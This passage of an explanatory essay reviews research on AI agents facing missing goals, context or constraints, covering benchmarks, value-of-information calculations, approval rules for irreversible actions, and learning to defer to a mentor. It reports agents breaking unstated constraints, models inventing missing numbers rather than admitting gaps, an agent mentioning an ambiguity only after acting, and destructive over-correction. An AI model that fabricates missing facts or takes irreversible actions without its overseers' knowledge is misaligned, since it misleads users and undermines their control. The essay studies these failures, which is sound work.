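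So GPT-5.5 could find many of these gaps but did not look for them by default. A model's score on a test like this depends partly on the habits that its harness and instructions encourage. But the new instructions included a warning that the agent would fail unless it asked, which revealed that there was something to ask about. A real overseer who has forgotten to mention the legal hold would not give that warning. And since every HiL-Bench task has gaps, the comparison can't show how many pointless questions the same instructions would produce on a complete task.

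### Missing constraints rarely prompt a question

Every gap in HiL-Bench prevents a correct result, but an agent that is missing a constraint can still finish its task. In AM-Bench (October 2026), Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and versions of DeepSeek V4 from July and August 2026. They reported results for unclear and absent constraints separately. Agents finished 77.0% of tasks with full information and 77.5% with the constraint absent, but every finished run without the constraint violated it.

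The agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% of runs with missing context (here meaning details such as which files to use), and 4.9% of runs with a missing constraint. This order makes sense because an agent can keep working without knowing a rule, but gets stuck without a goal or an input file.

These questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked, they substituted the same agent's average result under full information. On that assumption, the share of runs that finished the task and kept to the rules rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing. When the constraint is missing, it rises from zero to only 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

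The zero is poor evidence that agents are careless, as one of the tasks shows. The agent has to find meeting times for a customer review. The complete version forbids it to open a "readiness profile" and a "validation packet", and describes both as private and unnecessary. The incomplete version drops the ban, gives the two items harmless descriptions, and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". A conscientious human assistant would probably open them too.

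The runs with an unclear constraint are a fairer test of judgment because the agent had a visible reason to wonder. In this version of the same scheduling task, the instructions told the agent to decide whether it needed the profile and not to retrieve anything clearly secret, while the tool descriptions made both items sound like part of the job. Across all 48 tasks, agents with an unclear constraint kept to the full rules in 46.6% of runs and asked in only 5.8%.

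How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The researchers ran Codex in a non-interactive mode with approvals switched off, which does little to encourage questions. Rates like 4.9% therefore describe particular combinations of model, harness and settings.

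An agent sometimes stops without asking for the context it lacks. The researchers closely examined one combination, GLM-5.3 in Codex, in which 112 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but within the rules. The agent asked for the goal in 55 of those runs and just stopped in the other 57.

### Reports that answer a different question

Missing context is even less likely to stop an agent that writes a report, since no test fails and no file is missing. Deep research agents search the web in many steps and then write a long answer with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues studied what people leave out of their questions to these agents. They collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who reworded a question whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the last wording included something missing from the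 first. Most often this was scope (45%), such as a time period or a group of patients, followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions and gave the edited questions to three agents. They sorted the responses into three groups by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing. They call the last group "unaware", though such an agent may well have the concept it failed to use. The table gives the range across three sets of questions with all three kinds of detail removed.

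| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The answers covered much less of what the user originally wanted to know, scoring 26% to 65% lower. Yet the citations supported the text about as well as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score halved.

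Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of four comparisons, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. But the researchers point out that agents may only mention a gap when it is a bad one, and any guess is likely to fail on those questions. The scores also don't measure the benefit of letting a reader see an assumption and correct it, so these results are not a reason for agents to leave their assumptions unstated.

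When a question left out its scope or other details, a larger share of the agents' search terms came from neither the question nor any document they had found. Those terms presumably came from the model's training. Wen and colleagues suggest monitoring this share as a possible sign that the user has left something out.

A simpler check is to run a model several times and see whether the answers agree. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 400 questions about short passages of text. Without the passage, the model's answers usually varied, which is a useful sign that context is missing. But in about 10% of cases it gave the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers don't guarantee that a model has the right context. For example, it kept answering "Asian Football Confederation" when asked what AFC stands for, though the question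 came from a passage about American football.

### Does more reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of whether thinking for longer helps agents catch gaps, found that they caught fewer when they thought for longer. It collected more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, someone gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without mentioning the dog's weight. A model "abstains" if it says it doesn't know, asks for the weight or otherwise avoids a definite answer, which is a looser standard than asking a good question.

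The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. When the researchers let one of them, s1, reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Sometimes the model invented the missing number.

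Two models are weak evidence for a general claim, and both are now old. OpenAI's o1, which the researchers also tested at different levels of reasoning effort, gave mixed results. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found a similar pattern with more pairs of models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They also tested people, and the 83 participants whose answers they analysed took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their working but carried on, writing at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and probably more.

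Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained several small models to stop sooner. If a model's working has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention that something is missing, the reward is:

Reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains, its reward is 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 but 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40. After this training, the models abstained correctly more often, by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points on average. Their reasoning was 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

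Another of their results suggests that long reasoning was not what kept the models from abstaining. When they trained the same models with a reward for correctness alone, abstention also improved, although the reasoning on unanswerable questions stayed nearly as long as before (1,170 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 1,261). Both kinds of training used the same data, in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable and abstaining on those counted as correct.

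So the length of the reasoning probably matters less than what the model learned to do with it. A model whose training always rewarded an answer will use extra thinking time to produce one, making up the missing information if necessary. The models tested had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and were told in their instructions that information might be missing. The experiment shows that reasoning and abstention can improve together, but not how far the leading labs have achieved this.

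### Why models guess

Suppose a model trains on problems where a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. If a problem omits a detail, such as a dog's weight, and the model has a 5% chance of guessing it, a guess earns 0.05 points on average, while pointing out the omission earns nothing. Over millions of problems, the model learns to guess. Elfeki and colleagues point out that common benchmarks also encourage guessing, because a lucky guess scores as well as an answer from an agent that checked.

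Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the final stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. But for questions with missing context, the sharpest fall came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example answers. The researchers suspect that few of those examples involved missing information. Rewards for finishing are therefore only part of the explanation, since a model trained on few examples of pointing out a gap has had little chance to learn how.

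No model in the April test found more than half of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because models know so much about standard engineering practice that they always have a plausible default. Guessing is often the right thing to do, though, because the default is frequently fine in ordinary work, and a programmer who had to confirm every default would soon stop using the agent.

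If training created the habit, different training should be able to change it, and so far it has. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (April 2026), Qiu, Wu and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and deleted a sentence containing a number needed to solve them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised 4.6% of these problems as incomplete. A warning in the instructions that information might be missing raised this to 45.7%, and training raised it to 90.8%. During training, the model received the missing number if it asked, and could then solve the problem. The reward for asking halved with every turn the model delayed. Half of the training problems were complete, and the model lost points for asking for information on those, so it could not succeed by always asking.

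A missing number in an arithmetic problem is one of the easiest gaps to notice. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a medium-sized open model, on harder tasks of their own. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that asked about a gap and lost 0.1 for each that did not or that repeated an earlier question. At the end it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the work, reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that the model also solved more tasks.

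A model trained only on SQL tasks also got better at asking on software tasks, and the reverse was true. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. That may be right, since its questions became more precise as well as more successful. But both sets of tasks use the same question tool and the same style of gap, and every task has at least three gaps, so a model could do well by learning that something is always missing. Mixing in tasks with nothing missing, as in the arithmetic training, would help to tell these explanations apart.

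### Gaps that somebody planted

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves. This makes scoring possible, but it limits what readers can conclude from the scores.

The tests don't measure how often real instructions have serious gaps. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost always failed without help, so a solve rate of 38% doesn't estimate how often an agent succeeds in an office. Many office instructions are complete enough, and many gaps have an obvious answer.

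The selection also removes some of the hardest cases. HiL-Bench rejects any gap that "no reasonable engineer would even think to consider" from the task. The rule is sensible, because without it annotators could plant absurd requirements and blame the agent for missing them. But it would probably exclude the legal hold, since clearing a disk gives an engineer no reason to think of one particular customer's lawsuit. An agent that looks carefully can discover most of the remaining gaps, so these are known unknowns by the time it has to decide. AM-Bench does include constraints with no visible trace, and agents hardly ever asked about those.

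The simulated human is also unusually helpful. The ask_human tool responds immediately, however many questions the agent asks, and gives the correct answer for every gap on its list. The owner of the mail-order company, by contrast, has not heard about the migration.

Wen and colleagues came closest to studying naturally occurring gaps, because they took their categories from questions that people had really asked. But their records contain only gaps that the researchers who asked the questions later noticed and filled. If a report answered the wrong question but still satisfied its reader, nobody reworded the question, and the gap was not recorded.

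## When should an agent ask, and when should it act or hold back?

Suppose the agent at the mail-order company does think of a legal hold before it deletes a batch of old records. It can delete the batch, leave it alone or ask the owner. Decision theorists compare these options using the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before acting.

### What a question is worth

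Suppose that deleting the batch gains 10 points if there is no hold and loses 1,000 if there is one. Leaving the records alone gives 0, and asking costs 2 for the owner's time and the delay. If p is the chance of a hold, and the owner's answer is always right, the three options are worth:

Delete = 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Leave alone = 0

Ask = 10(1 − p) − 2 = 8 − 10p

If the agent asks first, it deletes the batch if there is no hold and otherwise leaves it alone, so it never suffers the big loss. Asking is better than deleting without asking when p is above 0.2%, and better than leaving the records alone when p is below 80%. At p = 5%, deleting without asking has an expected value of −40.5, compared with 7.5 for asking.

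The range is so wide because the possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain. If a wrongful deletion lost only 10 points, the agent should delete without asking whenever the chance of a hold was below 20%. So no single level of confidence is high enough for every decision. An agent that is 99% sure there is no hold should ask in the first case and delete in the second.

The result also depends on how reliable the owner's answer is. If she overlooks an existing hold 30% of the time, and the agent deletes the batch whenever she says there is no hold, asking is worth 10(1 − p) − 0.3 × 1,000p − 2, or 8 − 310p.

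| Chance of a hold | Delete | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who overlooks 30% of holds | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 7.99 | 7.69 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 5% | −40.5 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −899 | −1 | −271 | 0 |

When the chance of a hold is 5%, leaving the records alone is now the best option. If the owner said there was no hold, there would still be a 1.6% chance of one, and deleting is worthwhile only below about 1%. An agent that knew how often she overlooks holds would therefore leave the records alone whatever she said, so asking would only lose it 2 points. For asking to be worthwhile at 5%, she would have to overlook fewer than 15% of holds.

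In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, simulates the answers to several possible questions, and asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. They compared it with alternatives such as asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task.

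The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty per question, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities would expect to do at least as well as one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The method also needs a list of things the user might want, and it can't value questions about anything not on the list.

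### An agent that sees nothing to ask about

If an agent has never considered legal holds, it effectively sets p to zero. It calculates that deleting is worth 10 and asking is worth 8, so it deletes. Raising the penalty for destroying evidence from 1,000 points to a million would not change its decision, because the agent multiplies the penalty by zero.

*Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) describes the same problem for an official who must approve or reject a project and can first pay for a study of its hazards. If the official knows that a serious hazard is possible, they order the study and approve the project only if the study finds no such hazard. If they have never thought of the hazard, they calculate that the study is worth nothing because it could not change their decision, and they approve the project without it.

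More generally, they point out that a cautious rule can never do better than picking the option with the highest expected value when both are judged by the decision-maker's own incomplete model. If that model leaves out a danger, the agent's reason for caution therefore has to come from its record of past surprises or from somebody who knows more about the situation.

Asking can even make an unaware agent do worse. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that, under a broad range of conditions, rational agents should expect to do at least as well if they gather information before they act. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that this can fail for an agent that is unaware of something, even if its probabilities are correct for everything it is aware of. Galanis attributes the failure to the agent misunderstanding what it can learn from changes in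 its own awareness.

A simpler mistake can do similar damage. Suppose the agent's only worry is that the company may need the records for tax. If it couldn't ask, it would leave them alone. Instead, it asks about tax, the owner truthfully says she doesn't need them for that, and the agent deletes records that are under legal hold.

### Reserving some probability for surprises

One remedy is to have the agent set aside some probability for things it has not thought of. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, do this with two extra numbers. For each action, ξ is the agent's guess at the chance of a surprise that its model cannot explain, and v* is its guess at what such a surprise would be worth:

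Value of an action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value in the agent's own model)

Their example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras and does not foresee that people will breed cobras to collect it. His model predicts a result of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty leads to −5. If he had allowed for some chance that the bounty would backfire and lead to −5, and assumed that doing nothing carried no such risk, he would still have paid it unless he put that chance above 25%.

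If the agent at the mail-order company sets v* at −1,000 for deletion, it will leave the records alone once ξ is above about 1%. It doesn't need to have heard of legal holds, but it does need reasonable values for ξ and v*, which are both guesses in the model. The agent deletes the evidence if ξ is too low, and does nothing if ξ is too high for every action. The reserve is useful only if it is larger for risky kinds of action, such as deleting a file, than for safe ones, such as reading it.

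The reserve also supports holding back more strongly than asking. To judge whether an open question is worth asking, such as "Is there any reason not to delete these?", the agent must also guess how likely the answer is to reveal the problem. If ξ is 5%, that chance must be above 85% for asking to be better than leaving the records alone. Few owners are likely to reveal the problem that reliably when the question doesn't mention legal holds.

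### Rules for actions that cannot be undone

The agent could instead follow a rule that does not depend on its estimate of the danger. Grant and Quiggin compare two such rules. The stricter one excludes any plan that could lead to an unpleasant surprise, as long as a safe option exists, so the agent would never delete anything. It even excludes the official's study, because paying for a study and then rejecting the project is worse than rejecting it at once.

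The milder rule allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss to a known amount. The official can order the study, and the agent can ask a reliable owner, because both can still back out and lose only what they spent finding out. Grant and Quiggin conclude that the milder rule does better than the strict one if a bad surprise is less likely than not.

The strict rule also makes it hard for an agent to learn that it is too cautious. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that prays every morning so that the sun will rise. The tribe has never missed a day, so it has never seen the sun rise without a prayer. An agent that never deletes anything likewise never finds out which deletions would have been harmless.

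A company can base the rule on what the agent can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from reading a file to sending a message to an outsider, which nobody can fully take back. By default, the agent needs approval for any action that isn't exactly restorable. An action qualifies as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

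This rule protects the records under the hold even if the agent has never heard of legal holds. Only the company can work out that the rule is worthwhile. By the earlier calculation, asking a reliable owner before every permanent deletion is worthwhile if more than one batch in 500 is under a hold. The owner would then see up to 499 requests about harmless deletions for each one about records under a hold.

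To estimate how many approval requests such a rule would create, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their version also covered actions that could leak data the agent had read. It would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.57 times per run, and for roughly a fifth of the agent's actions.

Saving a copy first can, in principle, make a risky action reversible, but in a simulation limited to additions to files, it removed only one of the requests in the harmless runs. Restoring a copy can also cause damage. In the researchers' experiments, restoring an old version of a file erased changes someone else had made in the meantime.

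Blocking risky actions changes what agents do. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users told them that their correct work was wrong. With GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, blocking destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time cut harmful over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to find evidence first cut it by about 69%. These agents faced false accusations rather than missing facts, but the block does not depend on the agent recognising either problem.

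A fixed rule can still miss cases that the people who wrote it didn't foresee. If the company requires approval only for deletions, the agent could move the old records to another folder without asking on the night of the migration, and the new system might never receive them.

### Asking is not the same as deferring

An agent that asks for information requests a fact or a preference and still makes the decision. Before deleting records, for example, it might ask "Are any of these records under legal hold?", but only if it has thought of legal holds. An agent that defers lets someone else decide, for instance by sending the owner the list and letting her choose which records to delete. The agent doesn't need to know what it is missing, and the owner can use her tacit knowledge when she sees the names. But reading the list takes her longer than answering one question, and she may not know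 what the agent has learned from the files.

The agent can also do the reversible part of the job first. It could clear temporary files, move the old records to cheaper storage, and ask only about permanent deletion. Suppose moving the records gains 6 of the 10 points and risks nothing. At a 5% chance of a hold, this is nearly as good as asking an owner who is always right, and much better than asking one who overlooks 30% of holds.

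Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, helps explain when this works. Suppose two situations are equally likely, but the decision-maker has thought of only one. If preparing for one means giving up the same amount of preparation for the other, becoming aware of the second situation has no value without information about which will occur. If a single precaution covers both at no extra cost, awareness has all the value and information adds nothing. Quiggin proves that the two values add up to the same total across decisions with the same best possible results. Cheap storage is close to a precaution that covers both situations, because an agent that knows only that some old records might matter can move them all without finding out which.

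Declining means leaving the records alone and telling the owner that the job isn't done. It is the best option when a mistake would do serious harm and nobody available has a reliable answer. The company keeps paying for storage, but it can still delete the records later.

Telling the owner afterwards does not replace any of these. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tests with cancellation requests that could refer to more than one item. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, but only after completing the cancellation.

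### Does the overseer know better?

A common design makes an agent ask whenever its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the traditional version rejection learning and trace it back to work by Chow. The model can pass on a case instead of deciding it, and each pass has the same fixed cost. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which replaces the fixed cost with the errors that the next decision-maker would make:

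Rejection: pass if the model's expected error > the fixed cost of passing

Learning to defer: pass if the model's expected error > the overseer's expected error

The two rules are equivalent if the overseer is equally reliable on every case, but real overseers are more reliable on some cases than on others. In one example, a model knows that it is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, a rare kind of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide anyway. On illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass the case to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

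At the mail-order company, an agent that is unsure whether a file is corrupt has little reason to ask the owner, who can't tell either, but it may have good reason to ask the lawyer about a customer's records even when it is 98% sure they are useless.

Learning to defer can also help with unawareness because, as with blind spots, the agent can learn which cases to pass on without knowing why. But the agent needs enough past cases where the right decision is known, and a company with one lawsuit doesn't have them. Madras and colleagues avoided this shortage by using partly artificial data and simulated decision-makers.

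Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to agents that can get help from people or tools. They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They want to limit missed support, the share of cases where help would have mattered but the agent acted alone. They prove that an agent can meet such a limit with the fewest requests by asking whenever the value of support is above a threshold.

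Nobody knows this value in advance, so the method learns to estimate it. The agent can find out whether help matters in a given case only by getting it, so it also asks in a small random share of the cases where the estimate is low. The method then adjusts the threshold to keep missed support near the chosen limit.

They tested three older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. The household task is the closest to missing context, because a resident knew where things were and which constraints applied. In all 12 combinations of model and task, estimates learned from the text of each case led to fewer requests for support than letting the model decide, at the same rate of missed support. Estimates based only on the model's confidence sometimes led to more requests than letting the model decide.

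The method's guarantee is weak for rare problems. If the agent asks at random in 10% of low-value cases, the proven limit on missed support is still more than 60 percentage points above the target, at 95% confidence, after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered. The actual error in the tests settled near the target much sooner, but a small company may see only a few legal holds in a decade. Missed support also counts every miss equally, so a miss that leads to destroyed evidence counts the same as missing any other material improvement.

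More recent evidence also suggests that agents' confidence is a poor trigger. Lin, Lan and colleagues' *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) examined the stated confidence of four models during tasks of up to 50 steps. This confidence did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters is whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

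### Several agents and one overseer

An agent that knows what it is missing can often look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study agents that send questions to the same person, who is only sometimes available, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question and keep searching or working while it waits.

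Let r be the chance that the records contain the answer, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = r × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k)

If r is 60% and s is 50%, the chance that the next search finds the answer is 30% at first, 14% after two failures and 2% after five. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records.

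Wang and colleagues found that the best policy for an agent with nothing else to do sets one number of failed searches after which it should ask, and another after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. In their worked example, r and s are as above and the person is available half the time. The penalties are 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 for the person's time to answer. An agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. An agent that has not yet asked should do so at once if the extra penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

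An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for a reply but not while it searches for the answer itself. In one example, one more unit of independent work raised the chance that the agent needed a human answer from 50% to 75%, though it followed the best policy in both cases. So asking few questions doesn't show that an agent is using its overseer's time well.

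The right order for answering questions also depends on what the other agents need. Suppose agent A's task is urgent but the answer to its question is probably in the records, while agent B's answer probably isn't. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first. If a third agent, C, has a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first while A searches the records, because A will probably find its own answer and the person can then turn to C.

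Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as "search once, then ask". They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored the other agents' needs. This average comes from only ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted.

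The model assumes that each agent knows which fact it lacks and that the person's answers are always correct. It can help the agent decide when to ask about a legal hold it already suspects, but it does not help an agent that suspects nothing.

### When overseers stop reading

Employees at the AI company Anthropic have built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents, according to an internal study that Wang and colleagues cite. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that some agents ask questions even when the request is clear.

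Too many questions can also make the answers worse. Dong and colleagues warn that frequent questions can frustrate people and erode their trust, but their calculation gives every question the same penalty and doesn't account for answers getting worse as questions accumulate. Waghmare and Sufi counted requests in recordings, so their results don't show how carefully a person would have read each request.

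The deleted-records example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the owner reads up to 20 requests a day carefully and approves the rest unread, and each batch has a 5% chance of being under a hold. With 20 requests a day, each question is worth 7.5 points, for a total of 150. With 25, she approves a fifth of them unread, and the average question is worth −2.5 points, for a total loss of 62.5. The five extra questions make asking worse than leaving every record alone, even though each seemed worth asking on its own.

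The limit of 20 is invented, but the number of requests could easily be this high. At 1.57 requests per run, an owner whose agents complete 40 runs a day would receive about 63. The company could reduce that number by letting the agents check the lawyer's register of holds and having them move old records to cheap storage by default. The owner could then focus on the permanent deletions that the register can't settle.

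## What happens when an agent learns from a mentor who sees more than it does?

An owner who can read only a limited number of requests carefully would benefit from an agent that learns from her decisions and asks for her help less often each month. Researchers have designed agents that can defer to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action for them, and have proved that these agents eventually do as well as the mentor while rarely deferring. But the proofs assume that the mentor's decisions depend only on what the agent can also see.

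### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that avoids dangers nobody has described to it. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models. Each model uses the history so far and the agent's next action to give probabilities for what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive. The agent has a degree of belief in each model, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

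To choose an action, the agent takes models in order of belief until together they cover more than a share β of its total belief. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. Suppose β is 95% and the agent at the mail-order company has three models of what happens to old records:

| World-model | Belief | Value of deleting | Value of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs them | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
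| Staff sometimes need them | 26% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A court will want them | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |

Deleting has a higher expected value than archiving, 0.76 against 0.6. But the top two models cover 96% of the agent's belief, so it plans with those two. The worst case for deleting is then 0.5, so the agent archives the records. If β were 97%, the agent would also have to consider the court, and the worst case for deleting would be 0.

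Such a cautious agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers. It also has a collection of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor chooses. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to its belief in them, and compares two values:

X = value of acting like that mentor in that world

Y = the agent's own worst-case value

Defer if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

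Z is a random positive number, so the agent is more likely to defer the better the mentor seems. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6, the agent defers 15% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models. They prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before.

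This last result covers any event that the agent's models can recognise, such as somebody emptying the complaints folder. For each such event, the collection includes a doomed world, which is exactly like the true one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. No earlier observation can count against the doomed world, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the doomed world in its planning, so emptying the folder has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if every option looks equally bad. The chance that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

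1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the doomed world. If w is one in a million, β has to be 99.999999% to guarantee a 99% chance.

The result is attractive because nobody has to define the danger. An agent that has never heard of legal holds would still avoid emptying a folder that nobody has ever emptied. However, the full calculation is intractable for all but very simple collections of models, and the long-run results set no limit on how long they take to hold.

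### A mentor who can see the ice

In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor's policy and the world both depend only on the history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent has that whole history, so the model cannot represent a fact that only the mentor sees. The following example is based on their definitions but is not a result from their paper.

A mentor drives the same road every day. On a random half of the days there is ice, which only she can see. Driving slowly always earns a reward of 0.6. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice. She drives fast on dry days and slowly on icy ones, and averages 0.8. The agent watches and records her speed and her reward. In its record, driving fast always earned 1 and driving slowly always earned 0.6, so it concludes that it should drive fast every day.

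| Policy | Dry days | Icy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor's | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always slow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast on half the days, at random | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| Always fast | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The agent would have done better if it had never seen the mentor and had always driven slowly.

Pessimism doesn't prevent this. If the agent drives fast every day, half of its drives will go badly. But a world-model that predicts this gives a run of 20 perfect fast drives a probability of about one in a million, so the agent has almost ruled that model out by the time it takes over. The result about new events doesn't help either, because the mentor has driven fast many times. Driving fast on ice would be new, but the history doesn't include the ice, so the agent can't distinguish driving fast on ice from ordinary fast driving.

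In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent learns to favour the better action, and they suggest that we might be glad it can outdo its mentor. The agent on the icy road sees a very similar record, in which its mentor takes the worse action about half the time for no visible reason. Until it takes over, the agent cannot tell whether its mentor is wasting reward, as in the coin example, or avoiding accidents, as on the icy road.

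Once the agent drives fast itself, it starts to get rewards of 0.1. But the world-models have no input for who chose an action, so the agent pools its own results with the mentor's. Suppose a simpler agent that just compares average rewards has watched the mentor make 50 fast drives. Its average for driving fast will stay above 0.6, the reward for driving slowly, until it has made about 400 fast drives of its own. A pessimistic agent would probably slow down sooner, but it would then settle for 0.6 and see no reason to defer to the mentor. It estimates the value of acting like her by assuming she chooses a speed without seeing the road, and on that assumption she can do no better than the agent.

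This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's theorems, which assume that the agent's collection of world-models includes a true one. Here none is true, because the reward for driving fast depends on who made the decision. One repair is to treat "let the mentor decide" as a third action with its own record. The agent could then learn that deferring earns 0.8 while its own best choice earns 0.6, and it would defer every day.

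A log of who made each decision would also help the overseer. If an action turns out well when she chooses it and badly when the agent does, she probably knows something the agent doesn't. At the mail-order company, though, this evidence might come too late. Suppose the owner has deleted hundreds of old records herself, always skipping the ones she knew the lawyer needed. The agent has seen only harmless deletions, and nobody may notice its first harmful deletion until a court asks for the record.

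### When an agent treats its own choices as evidence

An agent can also misread its own actions, by treating them as if someone better informed had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion, and others call it causal delusion. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is a correct prediction about her. If an agent uses the same model to act, it picks a box at random and is then certain that it will find the prize. The real chance is one half:

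P(prize in box 1 | the expert chose box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2

The word "do" marks an action that the agent chose without the expert's knowledge. The agent can learn from the results of such an action, but not from having taken it. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

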